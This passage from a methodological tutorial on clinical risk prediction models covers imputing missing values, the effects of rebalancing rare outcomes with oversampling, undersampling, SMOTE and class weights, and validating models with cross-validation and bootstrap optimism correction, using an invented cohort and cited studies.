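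For the invented cohort, reasonable candidates would be median imputation with a missing indicator, regression imputation with and without an indicator, and gradient-boosted trees that accept missing values. Fitting a separate submodel for each pattern of missing data is a poor choice because only 9 of the untested patients died. Carrying the last value forward would not help because most patients have no earlier lactate measurement at admission.

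### Repeating the imputation in every resample

The imputation model is part of the prediction model, and it can overfit too. Internal validation should therefore include it. Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2024), in *Combining missing data imputation and internal validation in clinical risk prediction models*, show how to combine bootstrapping with deterministic imputation, another name for regression imputation:

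1. Fit the imputation equations to the development data, leaving out the outcome, and fill the gaps.
2. Build the prediction model and measure its apparent performance.
3. Draw a bootstrap sample, which has as many patients as the original data but includes some of them more than once and others not at all. Go back to the data with gaps, refit the imputation equations to this sample and fill its gaps.
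4. Build a new prediction model on the sample. Measure its performance in the sample and in the original patients, and take the difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 500 bootstrap samples. The average difference is the optimism, which the developers subtract from the apparent performance.

In an example with artificial data modelled on breast cancer patients, the apparent AUROC was 0.722 and the corrected AUROC 0.717. In step 4, Mi and colleagues test each new model on the original patients, using the values imputed in step 1. A stricter test would impute those values with the equations from the bootstrap sample, because those equations are part of the model being tested.

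Mi and colleagues also compared their method with complete-case analysis in simulations with 11 predictors and either 750 or 3,500 patients. Complete-case analysis gave more biased estimates of performance in every scenario, even when the only missing data were 5% of one predictor's values. With 750 patients and six predictors each missing 15% to 60% of their values, the software could not fit a complete-case model in 58% of the simulated datasets. Imputing every missing value usually worked better than imputing only for predictors with many missing values or only for patients with few. The study used performance with complete data as the standard of comparison, so these results do not measure how well the models would work in patients with missing data.

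Groenwold's simulation showed that using patients' outcomes to fill in their missing values can make a model look too accurate. *Handling missing data*, a tutorial for the R package pminternal, appears to contain another example. In 800 simulated patients with complete data, the cross-validated AUROC was 0.80. When a quarter of the values were missing in three of the five predictors, multiple imputation gave 0.82. Losing data should not improve a model, so the probable explanation is that the tutorial's code uses the held-out patients' outcomes to fill in their missing values. Pattern submodels, which do not use outcomes in this way, gave 0.77.

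### Comparing predictions instead of filled values

Digitale and colleagues deleted values from a complete dataset to compare each filled value with the true one. Mean filling was the least accurate of the methods they tested. But when they used gradient-boosted trees to predict whether a child could safely come off the ventilator, mean filling did almost as well as the best method on balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It did relatively worse with the lasso, which cannot separate filled values from real ones as easily as trees can.

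Developers should calculate calibration separately for patients with and without missing data, because an error in a minority of patients can have little effect on the overall result. In the earlier example, mean filling made the predicted odds of death 1.5 times too high for the 600 untested patients. The model would predict about 13 deaths among them when only 9 occurred, an O:E ratio of 0.67. If the predictions for the other 1,400 patients were right on average, the ratio for the whole cohort would be 0.96, close to the ideal value of 1.

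Net benefit shows whether such an error affects decisions. Suppose mean filling led the model to flag 40 extra patients, of whom 3 died. True positives would rise to 43 and false positives to 237, and the net benefit at the 10% threshold would fall from 0.0089 to 0.0083. The loss is small because the extra patients had risks only slightly below the threshold.

Developers may not be able to tell which method is best from a small dataset. With 100 deaths and 1,900 survivors, the 95% confidence interval for an AUROC of 0.75 runs from about 0.69 to 0.81. The difference between two methods is less uncertain than this when both are tested on the same patients, because a sample that happens to be easy to predict raises both AUROCs. Developers should therefore calculate the difference within each resample and check how much it varies. If it is tiny or often changes sign, they can choose whichever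 method is simpler to run.

### How much the choice matters

Simple imputation methods often do as well as complex ones. Sisk and colleagues simulated 864 combinations of settings and also used critical care records. They found that regression imputation gave about the same predictive performance as multiple imputation. Adding an indicator for missing values improved the model in many cases but could make it worse when the chance of a value being missing depended on the outcome.

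Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods on real records in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*. They studied 30,862 periods in which a patient at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium had a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein. Of these, 970 (3.1%) led to a bloodstream infection. Each day, a model with 21 predictors estimated the risk of infection over the next seven days. The researchers split the data at random 100 times, each time fitting the imputation models to two-thirds of the admissions and applying them unchanged to the rest.

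The model with missing indicators had an average AUROC of 0.782 on the day it performed best, compared with 0.776 for median filling and 0.768 for regression imputation. Combining indicators with a more complex method raised the best AUROC only to 0.783. Random forest imputation estimated most of the missing values much better than the mean would have, but this hardly improved the predictions. Including the outcome in multiple imputation made no clear difference, probably because the outcome was only weakly related to the predictors.

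The 2025 preprint concluded that missing indicators were superior. The journal version (2026) gives the same top AUROCs but concludes that the imputation method had "minimal impact on predictive performance". The second conclusion fits the numbers better. The records covered two years at one hospital, so the study could not test whether the indicators would keep working at other hospitals or in later years.

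Median filling also did well in a much larger study of cardiovascular risk in people with diabetes. *Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches for imputing missing values* (Berkelmans, Read and colleagues, 2022) compared five methods, including conditional imputation and two kinds of submodels, in 419,533 people from a Swedish registry and 226,953 from a Scottish one. The c-statistic was about 0.82 in Sweden and 0.74 in Scotland with every method. The methods differed only when the researchers deleted people's ages at random. Age was the most important predictor, and median filling assigns the same age to a 45-year-old and an 80-year-old.

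*Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) examined when more accurate imputation improves prediction. The study used 19 general, non-clinical datasets with numerical outcomes and deleted 20% or 50% of the values completely at random. Values missing in this way are the easiest to impute, so any benefit from accurate imputation should be close to its maximum. The study combined four imputation methods with three prediction models, with and without missing indicators.

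Random forest imputation tended to give better predictions than filling in the mean, but the gain was barely noticeable for XGBoost, the strongest prediction model. Adding indicators for missing values also reduced the gain. Accurate imputation mattered much more when the researchers generated the outcome as a weighted sum of the predictors. Logistic regression assumes a similar relationship, so clinical models that use it may benefit more from good imputation than these general results suggest.

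Taken together, these studies suggest that developers should spend more effort on imputation when:

- an important predictor has gaps and other predictors can help to estimate it
- the model is a regression without missing indicators
- many values are missing, which affected performance more than the reason for the gaps did in Digitale and colleagues' study
- staff measure the same thing repeatedly, so that a recent value is a good guide to the current one.

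The last point explains why carrying the last value forward was generally the best method for the children on ventilators. Digitale and colleagues had partly used neighbouring values to create their complete dataset, which may have favoured this method. But it also did well on values that had never been missing. It might do much worse in a clinic where patients return once a year.

Simple imputation is already common. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine-learning models in surgery, found 93 studies that imputed missing values. Of these, 45 filled the gaps in a variable with a statistic from that variable alone, such as its mean, and 29 used multiple imputation. Another 22 studies excluded patients with missing data, which is harder to defend.

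### When the reasons for gaps change

If the hospital might start testing everyone, developers can only try different assumptions about untested patients' lactate. They might lower all the imputed lactate values by 0.5 and then by 1.0, rebuild the model each time and count how many patients cross the decision threshold. If few do, the model's decisions depend little on the assumption that values are missing at random.

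Another approach is to delete values from complete records in different patterns. Digitale and colleagues did this for five mechanisms and three amounts of missing data, and the mechanism had little effect. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Beyond Medical Statistics*, reviewed 46 studies of missing data methods for electronic health records. Of these, 29 simulated values missing completely at random, an easier case that is rarely realistic in a hospital.

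Even a brief change can make a missing indicator misleading. If the laboratory's lactate analyser breaks down for a day, results will be missing even for patients whose doctors are worried, and the model will score those patients as if their doctors were not. In the invented cohort, a patient whose risk should be 10% could get a prediction of about 2%, unless the other predictors explain why untested patients die less often.

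Slower changes can have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues found that doctors at Leuven rarely ordered ciclosporin, one of the study's 21 predictors, after 2017, so its value was usually missing from then on. They also imagine a hospital that starts requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check. A missing entry used to suggest that the nurse had found nothing wrong, but it would no longer be informative after the change.

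Test ordering can vary even within a week. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) examined how well models transferred to patients admitted at weekends. The number of laboratory tests was less informative for these patients, and models that relied on it performed worse. A neural network trained to predict both survival and the testing pattern transferred best.

Catoire and colleagues warn that such a shift can cancel out all the gain from using the pattern of gaps. Developers can cause one by filling gaps in the old records with measurements that will not be available in the clinic, which leaves the old data with fewer gaps than the new. A model that ignores the pattern avoids this problem if it correctly estimates risk from the known values. Digitale and colleagues left out missing-value indicators because changes in practice can make them unreliable.

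The developers of the cohort's model could limit the damage by recording why a lactate is missing. "Not ordered" reflects a doctor's judgement, while "ordered but not back yet" may not, so the indicator should cover only the first. The developers could also hide the lactate results of a random sample of tested patients and see how far the predictions for those patients fall. If an indicator improves the AUROC by only 0.005 but makes the model fail this check, it is not worth including.

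### Supplying the imputation model with the prediction model

A published prediction model is incomplete unless it specifies how to handle missing values. Otherwise, another hospital might replace a missing lactate value with its own average or with zero, and neither would match the method used in validation. Mi and colleagues point out that regression imputation is easy to publish or build into an online calculator because it consists of a few equations.

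For the invented cohort, the developers should supply:

- the lactate equation, with its weights and the unit of each predictor
- a fallback for patients who lack a value that the equation needs
- the rule for when a lactate counts as missing, including how long the software waits for a result
- any missing indicator, and the placeholder value that goes with it
- the share of patients with missing lactate in the development data, here 30%, so that a hospital can tell whether its own patients differ
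- a few test patients with gaps and their correct predicted risks, so that programmers can check the software.

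## Whether to rebalance a dataset in which the outcome is rare

Only 5% of the patients in the invented cohort die. When a model has to give accurate risks, most of the evidence is against rebalancing the training data to contain equal numbers of deaths and survivors, although many developers would do so. Rebalancing makes the predicted risks too high and rarely improves the ranking of patients. Its main benefit is higher sensitivity, which developers can get more easily by lowering the decision threshold.

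### Why developers rebalance

Many machine-learning programs convert a predicted risk into a yes-or-no answer using a 50% threshold. When the outcome is rare, almost no patient has a risk that high. In the cohort, a model with an AUROC of 0.75 would predict survival for nearly everyone, so it would be about 95% accurate but miss almost all the deaths.

*Machine Learning–Based Prediction for High Health Care Utilizers* predicted which people with diabetes would spend a week or more in hospital the following year. Models trained on the unaltered data labelled almost all patients as non-cases, so the study rejected them as not useful. But their AUROCs were similar to those of models trained with random oversampling, and higher than those of models trained with a version of SMOTE. A lower classification threshold would probably have solved the problem.

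*What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* counted 131 surgical machine-learning studies in which the rarer outcome occurred in fewer than 20% of patients. More than half made no correction for the imbalance. Of the rest, 45 resampled the data and 11 changed the algorithm instead, for example by using class weights.

### Four ways to rebalance

Random undersampling discards non-events. In the cohort, the developers would keep all 100 deaths and a random 100 of the 1,900 survivors, leaving 200 patients instead of 2,000 to train the model. When half the patients have the event, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a Cox-Snell R² of about 0.18. With this R² and 20 parameters, the Riley shrinkage formula gives an expected calibration slope of about 0.68, compared with 0.80 for the full cohort.

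Random oversampling copies events. The developers keep every patient and draw from the 100 deaths at random, with replacement, until the dataset contains 1,900 deaths, so each one appears about 19 times. The copies add no information, and a flexible model may memorise the details of those 100 patients.

SMOTE creates artificial events instead of copies:

1. Pick a patient who died.
2. Find the five most similar patients among the others who died.
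3. Choose one of those five at random.
4. Create an artificial patient at a random point between the two, using x_new = x + λ(x_neighbour − x), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat until there are 1,800 artificial deaths.

Suppose the first patient is 70 with a lactate of 4.0, the neighbour is 80 with a lactate of 6.0, and λ is 0.3. The artificial patient is then 73 with a lactate of 4.6. The method works less well for categories, because no patient is partway between "diabetes" and "no diabetes". A variant called SMOTE-NC handles categories separately. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues warn in *Tipping the Balance* (2026) that SMOTE can also produce combinations of values that no real patient could have.

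Class weights leave the data alone and change how much each patient counts when the program fits the model. Logistic regression would maximise

Σ wᵢ × [yᵢ ln(pᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

where pᵢ is the predicted risk, yᵢ is 1 for a death and 0 for a survivor, and the weight wᵢ is 19 for a death and 1 for a survivor. This is the same as copying every death 19 times, so it distorts the risks in the same way.

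Developers must split off the test data first and then rebalance only the training data, whichever method they use. Otherwise, the model's performance can look better than it is, a problem that Blagus and Lusa (2015) examine in *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*.

### Why the predicted risks become too high

If 4 of 23 similar patients in the cohort died and 19 survived, their risk of death is 4/23, or 17%. Undersampling the whole cohort to equal numbers of deaths and survivors keeps every death but only one survivor in 19, so on average 4 deaths and 1 survivor remain from this group. A model trained on the remaining data will estimate the group's risk at 80%.

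Bayes' theorem gives the general correction. For a patient with predictor values x,

odds of the event = f/(1 − f) × LR(x)

where f is the real event fraction and LR(x), the likelihood ratio, is how much more common x is among patients with the event than among those without it. Random resampling changes the event fraction in the training data to g but leaves LR(x) as it was. The model therefore learns odds of g/(1 − g) × LR(x). Dividing one equation by the other gives

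true odds = model odds × [f/(1 − f)] / [g/(1 − g)]

The outcome's frequency is 5% in the cohort (f) and 50% in the rebalanced training data (g), so the correction divides the model's odds by 19. An output of 0.80 has odds of 4, so the corrected odds are 4/19 and the corrected risk is 0.17.

| Output of the rebalanced model | Corresponding risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 68% | 10% |
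| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 32% |

The correction subtracts the same amount, ln(19) ≈ 2.94, from the logit of every prediction, so the order of the patients and the AUROC don't change. Milder rebalancing needs a smaller correction. If the developers had raised the event fraction to 20% instead of 50%, an output of 50% would correspond to a risk of 17%.

### Lowering the threshold instead

An output of 50% from the rebalanced model corresponds to a true risk of 5%. A 50% threshold on that model therefore flags the same patients as a 5% threshold on an unaltered model, provided both models rank patients in the same order. The next table is based on that assumption, and on the assumption that the logits of the predicted risks are normally distributed, with the same variance in patients who die as in patients who survive.

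| Model | Threshold | Deaths flagged, of 100 | Survivors flagged, of 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 50% | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Unaltered | 10% | 40 | 200 |
| Unaltered | 5% | 68 | 600 |
| Rebalanced | 50% | 68 | 600 |
| Rebalanced, uncorrected | 10% | Nearly all | 1,835 |

Rebalancing appears to raise sensitivity from almost nothing to 68%, but lowering the threshold to 5% does the same without changing the data. It also makes explicit that one true positive is being treated as worth 19 false positives, which the hospital may not accept, since its own threshold is 10%. If staff applied that 10% threshold to the uncorrected risks from the rebalanced model, they would monitor almost everyone, and the net benefit would be −0.052, nearly as bad as the −0.056 from monitoring all 2,000 patients.

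Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, found the same equivalence in real patients. They built logistic regression models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, using 2,695 premenopausal women for training and 674 for testing. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. At a threshold of 50%, the models trained on unaltered data had a sensitivity of about 30% and a specificity of 96%. Lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the proportion of malignant tumours in the training data, gave a sensitivity of 69% to 75% and a specificity of 74% to 78%, similar to the rebalanced models at 50%.

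The AUROC was about 0.80 with or without rebalancing, but the rebalanced models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. At thresholds of 30% or more, their net benefit was negative, so referring nobody to a specialist would have been better than using them.

### Effects on ranking and calibration

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also simulated 24 scenarios, with event fractions of 1%, 10% and 30%, 3 to 24 predictors, and training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients. They built models on 2,000 training sets per scenario and tested them on 100,000 new patients. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE did not give a higher median AUROC than the original data in any scenario. Undersampling often lowered it, especially when there were few events and many predictors.

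For event fractions of 1%, 10% and 30%, the correction formula implies calibration intercepts of about −4.6, −2.2 and −0.8 after rebalancing to equal numbers of events and non-events. In the simulation, the median intercepts after rebalancing were at or below −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7, respectively. Models trained on unaltered data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03.

These results apply only to logistic regression. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the test to more flexible methods in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They simulated 18 scenarios, varying the event fraction (2%, 20% or 50%), the number of predictors (8 or 16) and the sample size (half, equal to or double the Riley minimum). For each scenario, they generated 2,000 datasets and built 30 models on each dataset, using six algorithms, each without rebalancing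 and with each of four rebalancing methods.

The table gives median results for an event fraction of 2%, 8 predictors and 1,797 patients, of whom about 36 had the event. Each cell shows the AUROC, followed by the calibration slope in brackets.

| Algorithm | Unaltered data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 (0.90) | 0.82 (0.54) | 0.84 (0.72) | 0.84 (0.62) |
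| Support vector machine | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.84 (0.96) | 0.80 (0.14) | 0.80 (0.16) |
| Random forest | 0.78 (0.63) | 0.82 (1.18) | 0.81 (0.53) | 0.80 (0.48) |
| XGBoost | 0.82 (0.84) | 0.79 (0.52) | 0.76 (0.25) | 0.78 (0.22) |

Rebalancing improved the ranking for the random forest and for the support vector machine, which separates the two groups with a boundary, but neither did better than logistic regression on unaltered data. XGBoost got worse with every kind of rebalancing. The two remaining algorithms, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, undersample by design, and both overestimated risk whenever the event rate was below 50%.

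Random forests with random oversampling were a partial exception and were often well calibrated in the simulations. This may be because trees that keep splitting put all the copies of a patient in the same final group, where the copies hardly change the result. But when Carriero and colleagues used real data to predict death within 90 days of admission to intensive care, every rebalanced model overestimated risk, including the random forest with random oversampling.

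Andersen and colleagues tested rebalancing on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and event fractions from 1.9% to 34.9%. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain those models, changing only the balance of the training data. The table shows the pooled changes in AUROC compared with training on unaltered data.

| Method | Change in AUROC | Statistically significant? |
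|---|---|---|
| Random oversampling | −0.002 | Yes |
| Random undersampling | −0.004 | No |
| SMOTE | −0.01 | Yes |

The Brier score worsened by between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the method. These are large increases for a rare outcome, because predicting a 5% risk for everyone in the invented cohort would give a Brier score of only 0.0475.

In one dataset, undersampling raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements, 1.85% of them low. However, the model's Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Its AUPRC also fell, from 0.22 to 0.19, so the gain in ranking did not extend to the patients at highest risk.

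The November 2026 review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues) describes two other large studies. Yang and colleagues (2024) developed and externally validated 1,566 models on four health databases. Random oversampling and undersampling generally did not raise the AUROC, and they led to overestimated risks. In a national dataset of more than 1.8 million surgical patients, Roesler and colleagues (2026) found poorer calibration after rebalancing. The model trained without rebalancing also had the highest net benefit.

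### The case for rebalancing

Intharah and colleagues searched PubMed for studies that measured calibration with and without oversampling. Of 14 such studies, 9 found that calibration was worse with oversampling, 4 found no harm and 1 had mixed results.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that SMOTE only slightly worsened the calibration of random forests and gradient-boosted trees. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk when patients are grouped by predicted risk, was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. Class weights barely changed it, at 0.058. SMOTE also raised the average AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867.

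These results are weak evidence about rare clinical outcomes. Only one of the five datasets was clinical, and in four of the five the event fraction was between 24% and 35%, so there was little imbalance to correct. In the fifth, where the event fraction was 1.4%, SMOTE raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.019 and undersampling raised it to 0.395. Liu attributes the error after undersampling largely to the training set of only about 50 cases, because a balanced random subsample of the same size did equally badly. But that subsample had the same artificial event fraction, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the small training set from the effect of the altered event fraction.

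Oversampling also helps some weaker algorithms. Intharah and colleagues cite a comparison by Kovács (2019) on 104 general datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for single decision trees. The comparison did not include strong ensemble methods, class weights or a tuned threshold.

Some clinical studies report gains from rebalancing, but many of these gains are in sensitivity or specificity at a single threshold. *Externally validated explainable machine learning for postoperative recurrence prediction in early-stage NSCLC* trained a random forest on 723 lung cancer patients, 52 of whom had a recurrence. In a separate cohort, sensitivity was 76% with or without undersampling, but specificity was 60% with it and 36% without. The AUROC was 0.68 with undersampling (95% CI 0.53 to 0.83) and 0.65 without, a difference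 that could easily be due to chance.

A gain in sensitivity from rebalancing may also not carry over to new patients. *Establishment and validation of a machine learning-based predictive model for in-hospital mortality* tested SMOTE on people with diabetes who had had a heart attack. With SMOTE, sensitivity in the internal validation set rose from 90% to 92%, while specificity fell from 73% to 65%. In external validation, sensitivity fell from 79% to 77% and specificity did not change. The AUROC was almost the same with and without SMOTE in both sets.

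Other studies do not show whether rebalancing helped. *Evaluating machine learning algorithms to Predict 30-day Unplanned REadmission (PURE) in Urology* (Welvaars, van den Bekerom and colleagues, 2023) describes a model to predict which urology patients would return to hospital within 30 days. About 10% did, and the researchers used SMOTE and undersampling to raise this to 36% in the training data. Their final model had an AUROC of 0.81, and they judged it safe for clinical use. They trained all their models on rebalanced data, so they could not compare them with a model trained on the original data.

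Welvaars and colleagues acknowledge that resampling distorted calibration, but argue that a model can still be useful if it discriminates well. This is reasonable if doctors use the model only to rank patients. If they read the output as a risk, an output of 50% would correspond to a true risk of about 16% under the correction formula, although the formula is only approximate for SMOTE. The published positive predictive value of 95% and negative predictive value of 31% fit a 10% readmission rate only if "positive" means that the patient was not readmitted. In that case, 31% of the patients predicted to return did so.

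The best practical argument for undersampling is that it saves computing time. *Machine learning methods to predict 30-day hospital readmission outcome among US adults*, which used a national database of pneumonia patients, chose it partly for this reason. When non-events far outnumber events, discarding many of them loses little information. The variance of an estimated difference in means between patients with and without the event is roughly proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of events and non-events. With a million records and 1,000 events, keeping ten non-events per event leaves 11,000 records and raises this variance by only about 10%, while keeping one per event would double it.

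### Whether recalibration repairs the damage

Researchers disagree about this partly because they have tested different corrections. The simplest is the formula that needs only the two event fractions. Piccininni and colleagues (2024) derived it as a "plug-in" correction and tested it on data from the International Stroke Trial. The formula is exact for random undersampling and oversampling if the model has correctly learned the risks in the rebalanced data. It cannot correct overfitting, including the extra overfitting from training on 200 patients instead of 2,000.

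The formula is less suitable for SMOTE, because the artificial patients SMOTE adds also change the mix of characteristics among patients with the event. When Liu applied the formula to gradient-boosted trees trained with SMOTE, the calibration error did not improve (0.090 before and 0.096 after).

Results from Andersen and colleagues suggest why. For their XGBoost model of undiagnosed diabetes, where the event fraction was 4%, the formula implies a calibration intercept of about −3.2 after rebalancing. The actual intercept was −3.27 with random oversampling and −3.42 with undersampling, but only −1.81 with SMOTE. The formula would therefore have overcorrected the SMOTE model and made its predicted risks too low.

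A second repair is to estimate the intercept from data. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues and Carriero and colleagues both tried this, and it corrected the average risk in nearly every case. But it leaves the calibration slope unchanged. XGBoost with SMOTE had a slope of 0.22 in the table above, so its predictions would still be far too extreme. This is the main reason Carriero and colleagues concluded that recalibration often fails.

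Liu used two more flexible corrections. Platt scaling estimates both an intercept and a slope, while isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls as the predicted risk rises. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.025. Both errors are lower than the unaltered models' 0.052. Liu concludes that one such correction removes the damage.

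These repairs fix calibration, but Liu's results do not show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than leaving the data alone. Liu did not recalibrate the unaltered models, and they might have improved just as much. Recalibration also used 30% of the training data, and after Platt scaling the AUROC was 0.848, slightly below the 0.850 of the unaltered models. In a further check, Liu made the comparison fairer by training the unaltered models on only 70% of the data. Their AUROC was 0.830, compared with 0.802 for SMOTE with Platt scaling.

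If rebalancing worsens a model's ranking of patients by risk, recalibration cannot repair it. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues therefore consider rebalancing followed by recalibration worthwhile only if rebalancing improves discrimination, which it seldom does.

### The debate in late 2026

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers measure success. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 110 general datasets, using six algorithms. SMOTE scored higher in 83.5% of comparisons on the G-mean, which is the square root of sensitivity times specificity, but in only 49.7% on AUROC and 34.3% on AUPRC. For random forests and gradient-boosted trees, tuning the threshold alone gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE.

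They also tested a recent version of TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, on 38 prediction tasks. SMOTE made it worse, lowering the AUROC by a median of 0.017 and raising the Brier score by 0.012.

The review concludes that oversampling helps weak algorithms that must output a yes or no, but is of little use or harmful when a strong algorithm, a tuned threshold or a calibrated probability is available. It found no study showing that SMOTE led to better decisions in practice.

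Applied studies often do not reflect this evidence. Intharah and colleagues reviewed 110 papers from medicine and other fields that applied resampling to a practical problem. Half of them (55) compared the resulting model with one trained on unaltered data, 9 tried class weights or a tuned threshold, and only 2 assessed calibration.

### Deciding what to do

If doctors will use the predicted risks, the developers should train on the unaltered data, set the threshold by weighing the benefits and harms of acting, and check calibration. The cohort's developers would keep all 2,000 patients and use the hospital's 10% threshold. Rebalancing cannot make up for having only 100 deaths. If the model ranks patients poorly, the developers should try another algorithm or penalised regression before they rebalance.

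If the hospital needs only a ranking, poor calibration does no direct harm. For example, a specialist team might have time to see only the 20 highest-risk patients each day, whatever their actual risks. The developers can then test rebalancing against class weights and unaltered data, comparing the AUROC and the number of events among the patients the team would see. They should adopt it only if the improvement is consistent across resamples, because with 100 deaths a gain of 0.01 in AUROC may well be noise. They should also label the output as a score, so that nobody mistakes it for a risk.

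If someone has already rebalanced the data, the best remedy is to retrain the model on the original records. When that is impossible, the repair depends on the method used:

- After random undersampling or oversampling, apply the correction formula, using the event fraction of the patients whom the model will score. Then check the calibration slope.
- After SMOTE, or if the method is unknown, estimate a new intercept and slope in patients who played no part in training and whose event fraction is the natural one. If only 30 of them had the event, the new slope will be very uncertain.
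- If no such patients are available, use the output only to rank patients.

A hospital also should not share SMOTE data as if they were anonymous. Every artificial patient lies on a line between two real ones, and Intharah and colleagues describe an attack that uses this to recover real records. On average, it recovered the records of 85% of the real patients with the rarer outcome, and every record it identified as real was real.

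## Testing a model on limited data without inflating the result

The invented cohort has only 100 deaths, and the developers need them both to build the model and to test it. If they test the model on the patients they built it from, its AUROC will look too high. If they set patients aside for testing, the model has fewer to learn from. Resampling methods use every patient for both, but the result is only trustworthy if the developers repeat every step that uses the data in each resample, which many published studies have not done.

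### A single random split

The simplest procedure is to set aside a random 30% of patients, build the model on the rest and test it once. In the cohort, this leaves 70 deaths for building the model and 30 for testing it.

Collins and colleagues advise against splitting a dataset into training and test sets in most cases. They drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients from a large trauma trial and built a logistic regression with 4 real predictors and 10 useless ones. Built on all 20,207 patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.815. In small samples, the apparent AUROC, measured on the patients used to build the model, ranged from 0.7 to almost 1. The AUROC in the held-out 30% also varied widely and was usually well below 0.815, partly because a model built on so few patients really is worse. In very large samples, apparent and held-out performance were nearly the same, so the split added no information.

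Hou, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Classification performance bias between training and test sets*, measured how much a model's test result can vary with the way the data are split. They used mammograms from 700 women whose biopsies had shown a very early form of breast cancer. Surgery then revealed invasive cancer in 114 of them, and the models were trained to predict which women had it. The researchers repeatedly divided the women at random into 400 for training and 300 for testing. For a logistic regression based on image measurements, the test AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, depending only on the split. A team that used a single split might therefore abandon the model or plan a trial of it because of chance.

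The split also affected which model looked best. In an earlier paper, the same group had compared several models on one split, and the model that performed best there was no longer the best after reshuffling. Logistic regression models that did well in training tended to do badly in testing, probably because a split that puts the easy cases in one set leaves the hard ones for the other.

A single split also makes it easy to cheat, since a researcher who dislikes the result can split the data again. A single split is still reasonable when a model takes too long to train repeatedly, or when two hospitals cannot legally combine their records. Collins and colleagues want both the training and test sets to be very large in these cases.

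### Cross-validation

In k-fold cross-validation, developers divide the patients into k equal groups, or folds, usually 5 or 10. They build a model on all the folds but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. With ten folds, each test in the cohort uses 200 patients, about 10 of whom died. The average over the ten tests estimates the performance of the final model, which the developers build on all 2,000 patients.

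With so few deaths per fold, the result depends on which patients land in the same fold. Developers can reduce this dependence by repeating cross-validation with new random folds and averaging the results. *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* (Smith, Seaman and colleagues, 2014) compared methods on pregnancy records. Repeated cross-validation and bootstrapping gave unbiased estimates of the AUROC. A single split, unrepeated cross-validation and leave-one-out cross-validation (in which each fold is one patient) gave estimates that were biased, less accurate or both.

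Cross-validation gives too high a result if developers use it to compare many versions of a model and then report the winner's score. The winner is usually a good model, but it also had some luck with these particular patients. Nested cross-validation avoids the problem by choosing the version on one set of patients and testing it on another:

1. Divide the patients into ten outer folds with the same share of deaths in each.
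2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. Divide the remaining 1,800 patients into five inner folds.
4. Use ordinary cross-validation on the inner folds to score every candidate version.
5. Take the version with the best score and build it on all 1,800 patients.
6. Test this model on the outer fold.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other outer folds and average the ten results.
8. Build the final model by applying steps 3 to 5 to all 2,000 patients.

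Different outer folds may choose different versions. This is acceptable because the estimate describes the whole procedure, including the choice.

*Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2026) compared ordinary and nested cross-validation on 32 radiomic datasets, which contain measurements that software extracts from medical scans. Most had a few hundred patients and more measurements than patients. Demircioğlu used each method to choose among dozens of model versions on half the patients, then tested the chosen model on the other half. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation estimated an average AUROC of 0.75, but the chosen models achieved 0.66. Nested cross-validation estimated 0.66. Across all the variants of ordinary cross-validation, the estimates were 0.06 to 0.13 too high. Demircioğlu selected measurements separately within each fold, so this gap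 came mainly from reporting the highest score among the versions.

Wainer and Cawley had earlier found no practical difference between the two methods. Demircioğlu largely confirmed this on 110 of their datasets, where ordinary cross-validation overestimated the AUROC by only about 0.01. Those datasets had fewer predictors and were much easier, with an average AUROC of 0.89. Nested cross-validation therefore matters most with many predictors, few patients and a weak signal, a combination common in clinical research.

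### Bootstrap optimism correction

The bootstrap, which an earlier section described together with imputation, estimates the optimism and subtracts it from the apparent performance. In brief:

1. Build the model on all the patients and measure its apparent AUROC.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample at random, with replacement, and repeat the entire model-building process on it.
3. Subtract the new model's AUROC in the original patients from its AUROC in the bootstrap sample.
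4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times, and subtract the average difference from the apparent AUROC.

As a formula, this is

corrected AUROC = A(m₀, s₀) − (1/B) × Σ [A(m_b, s_b) − A(m_b, s₀)]

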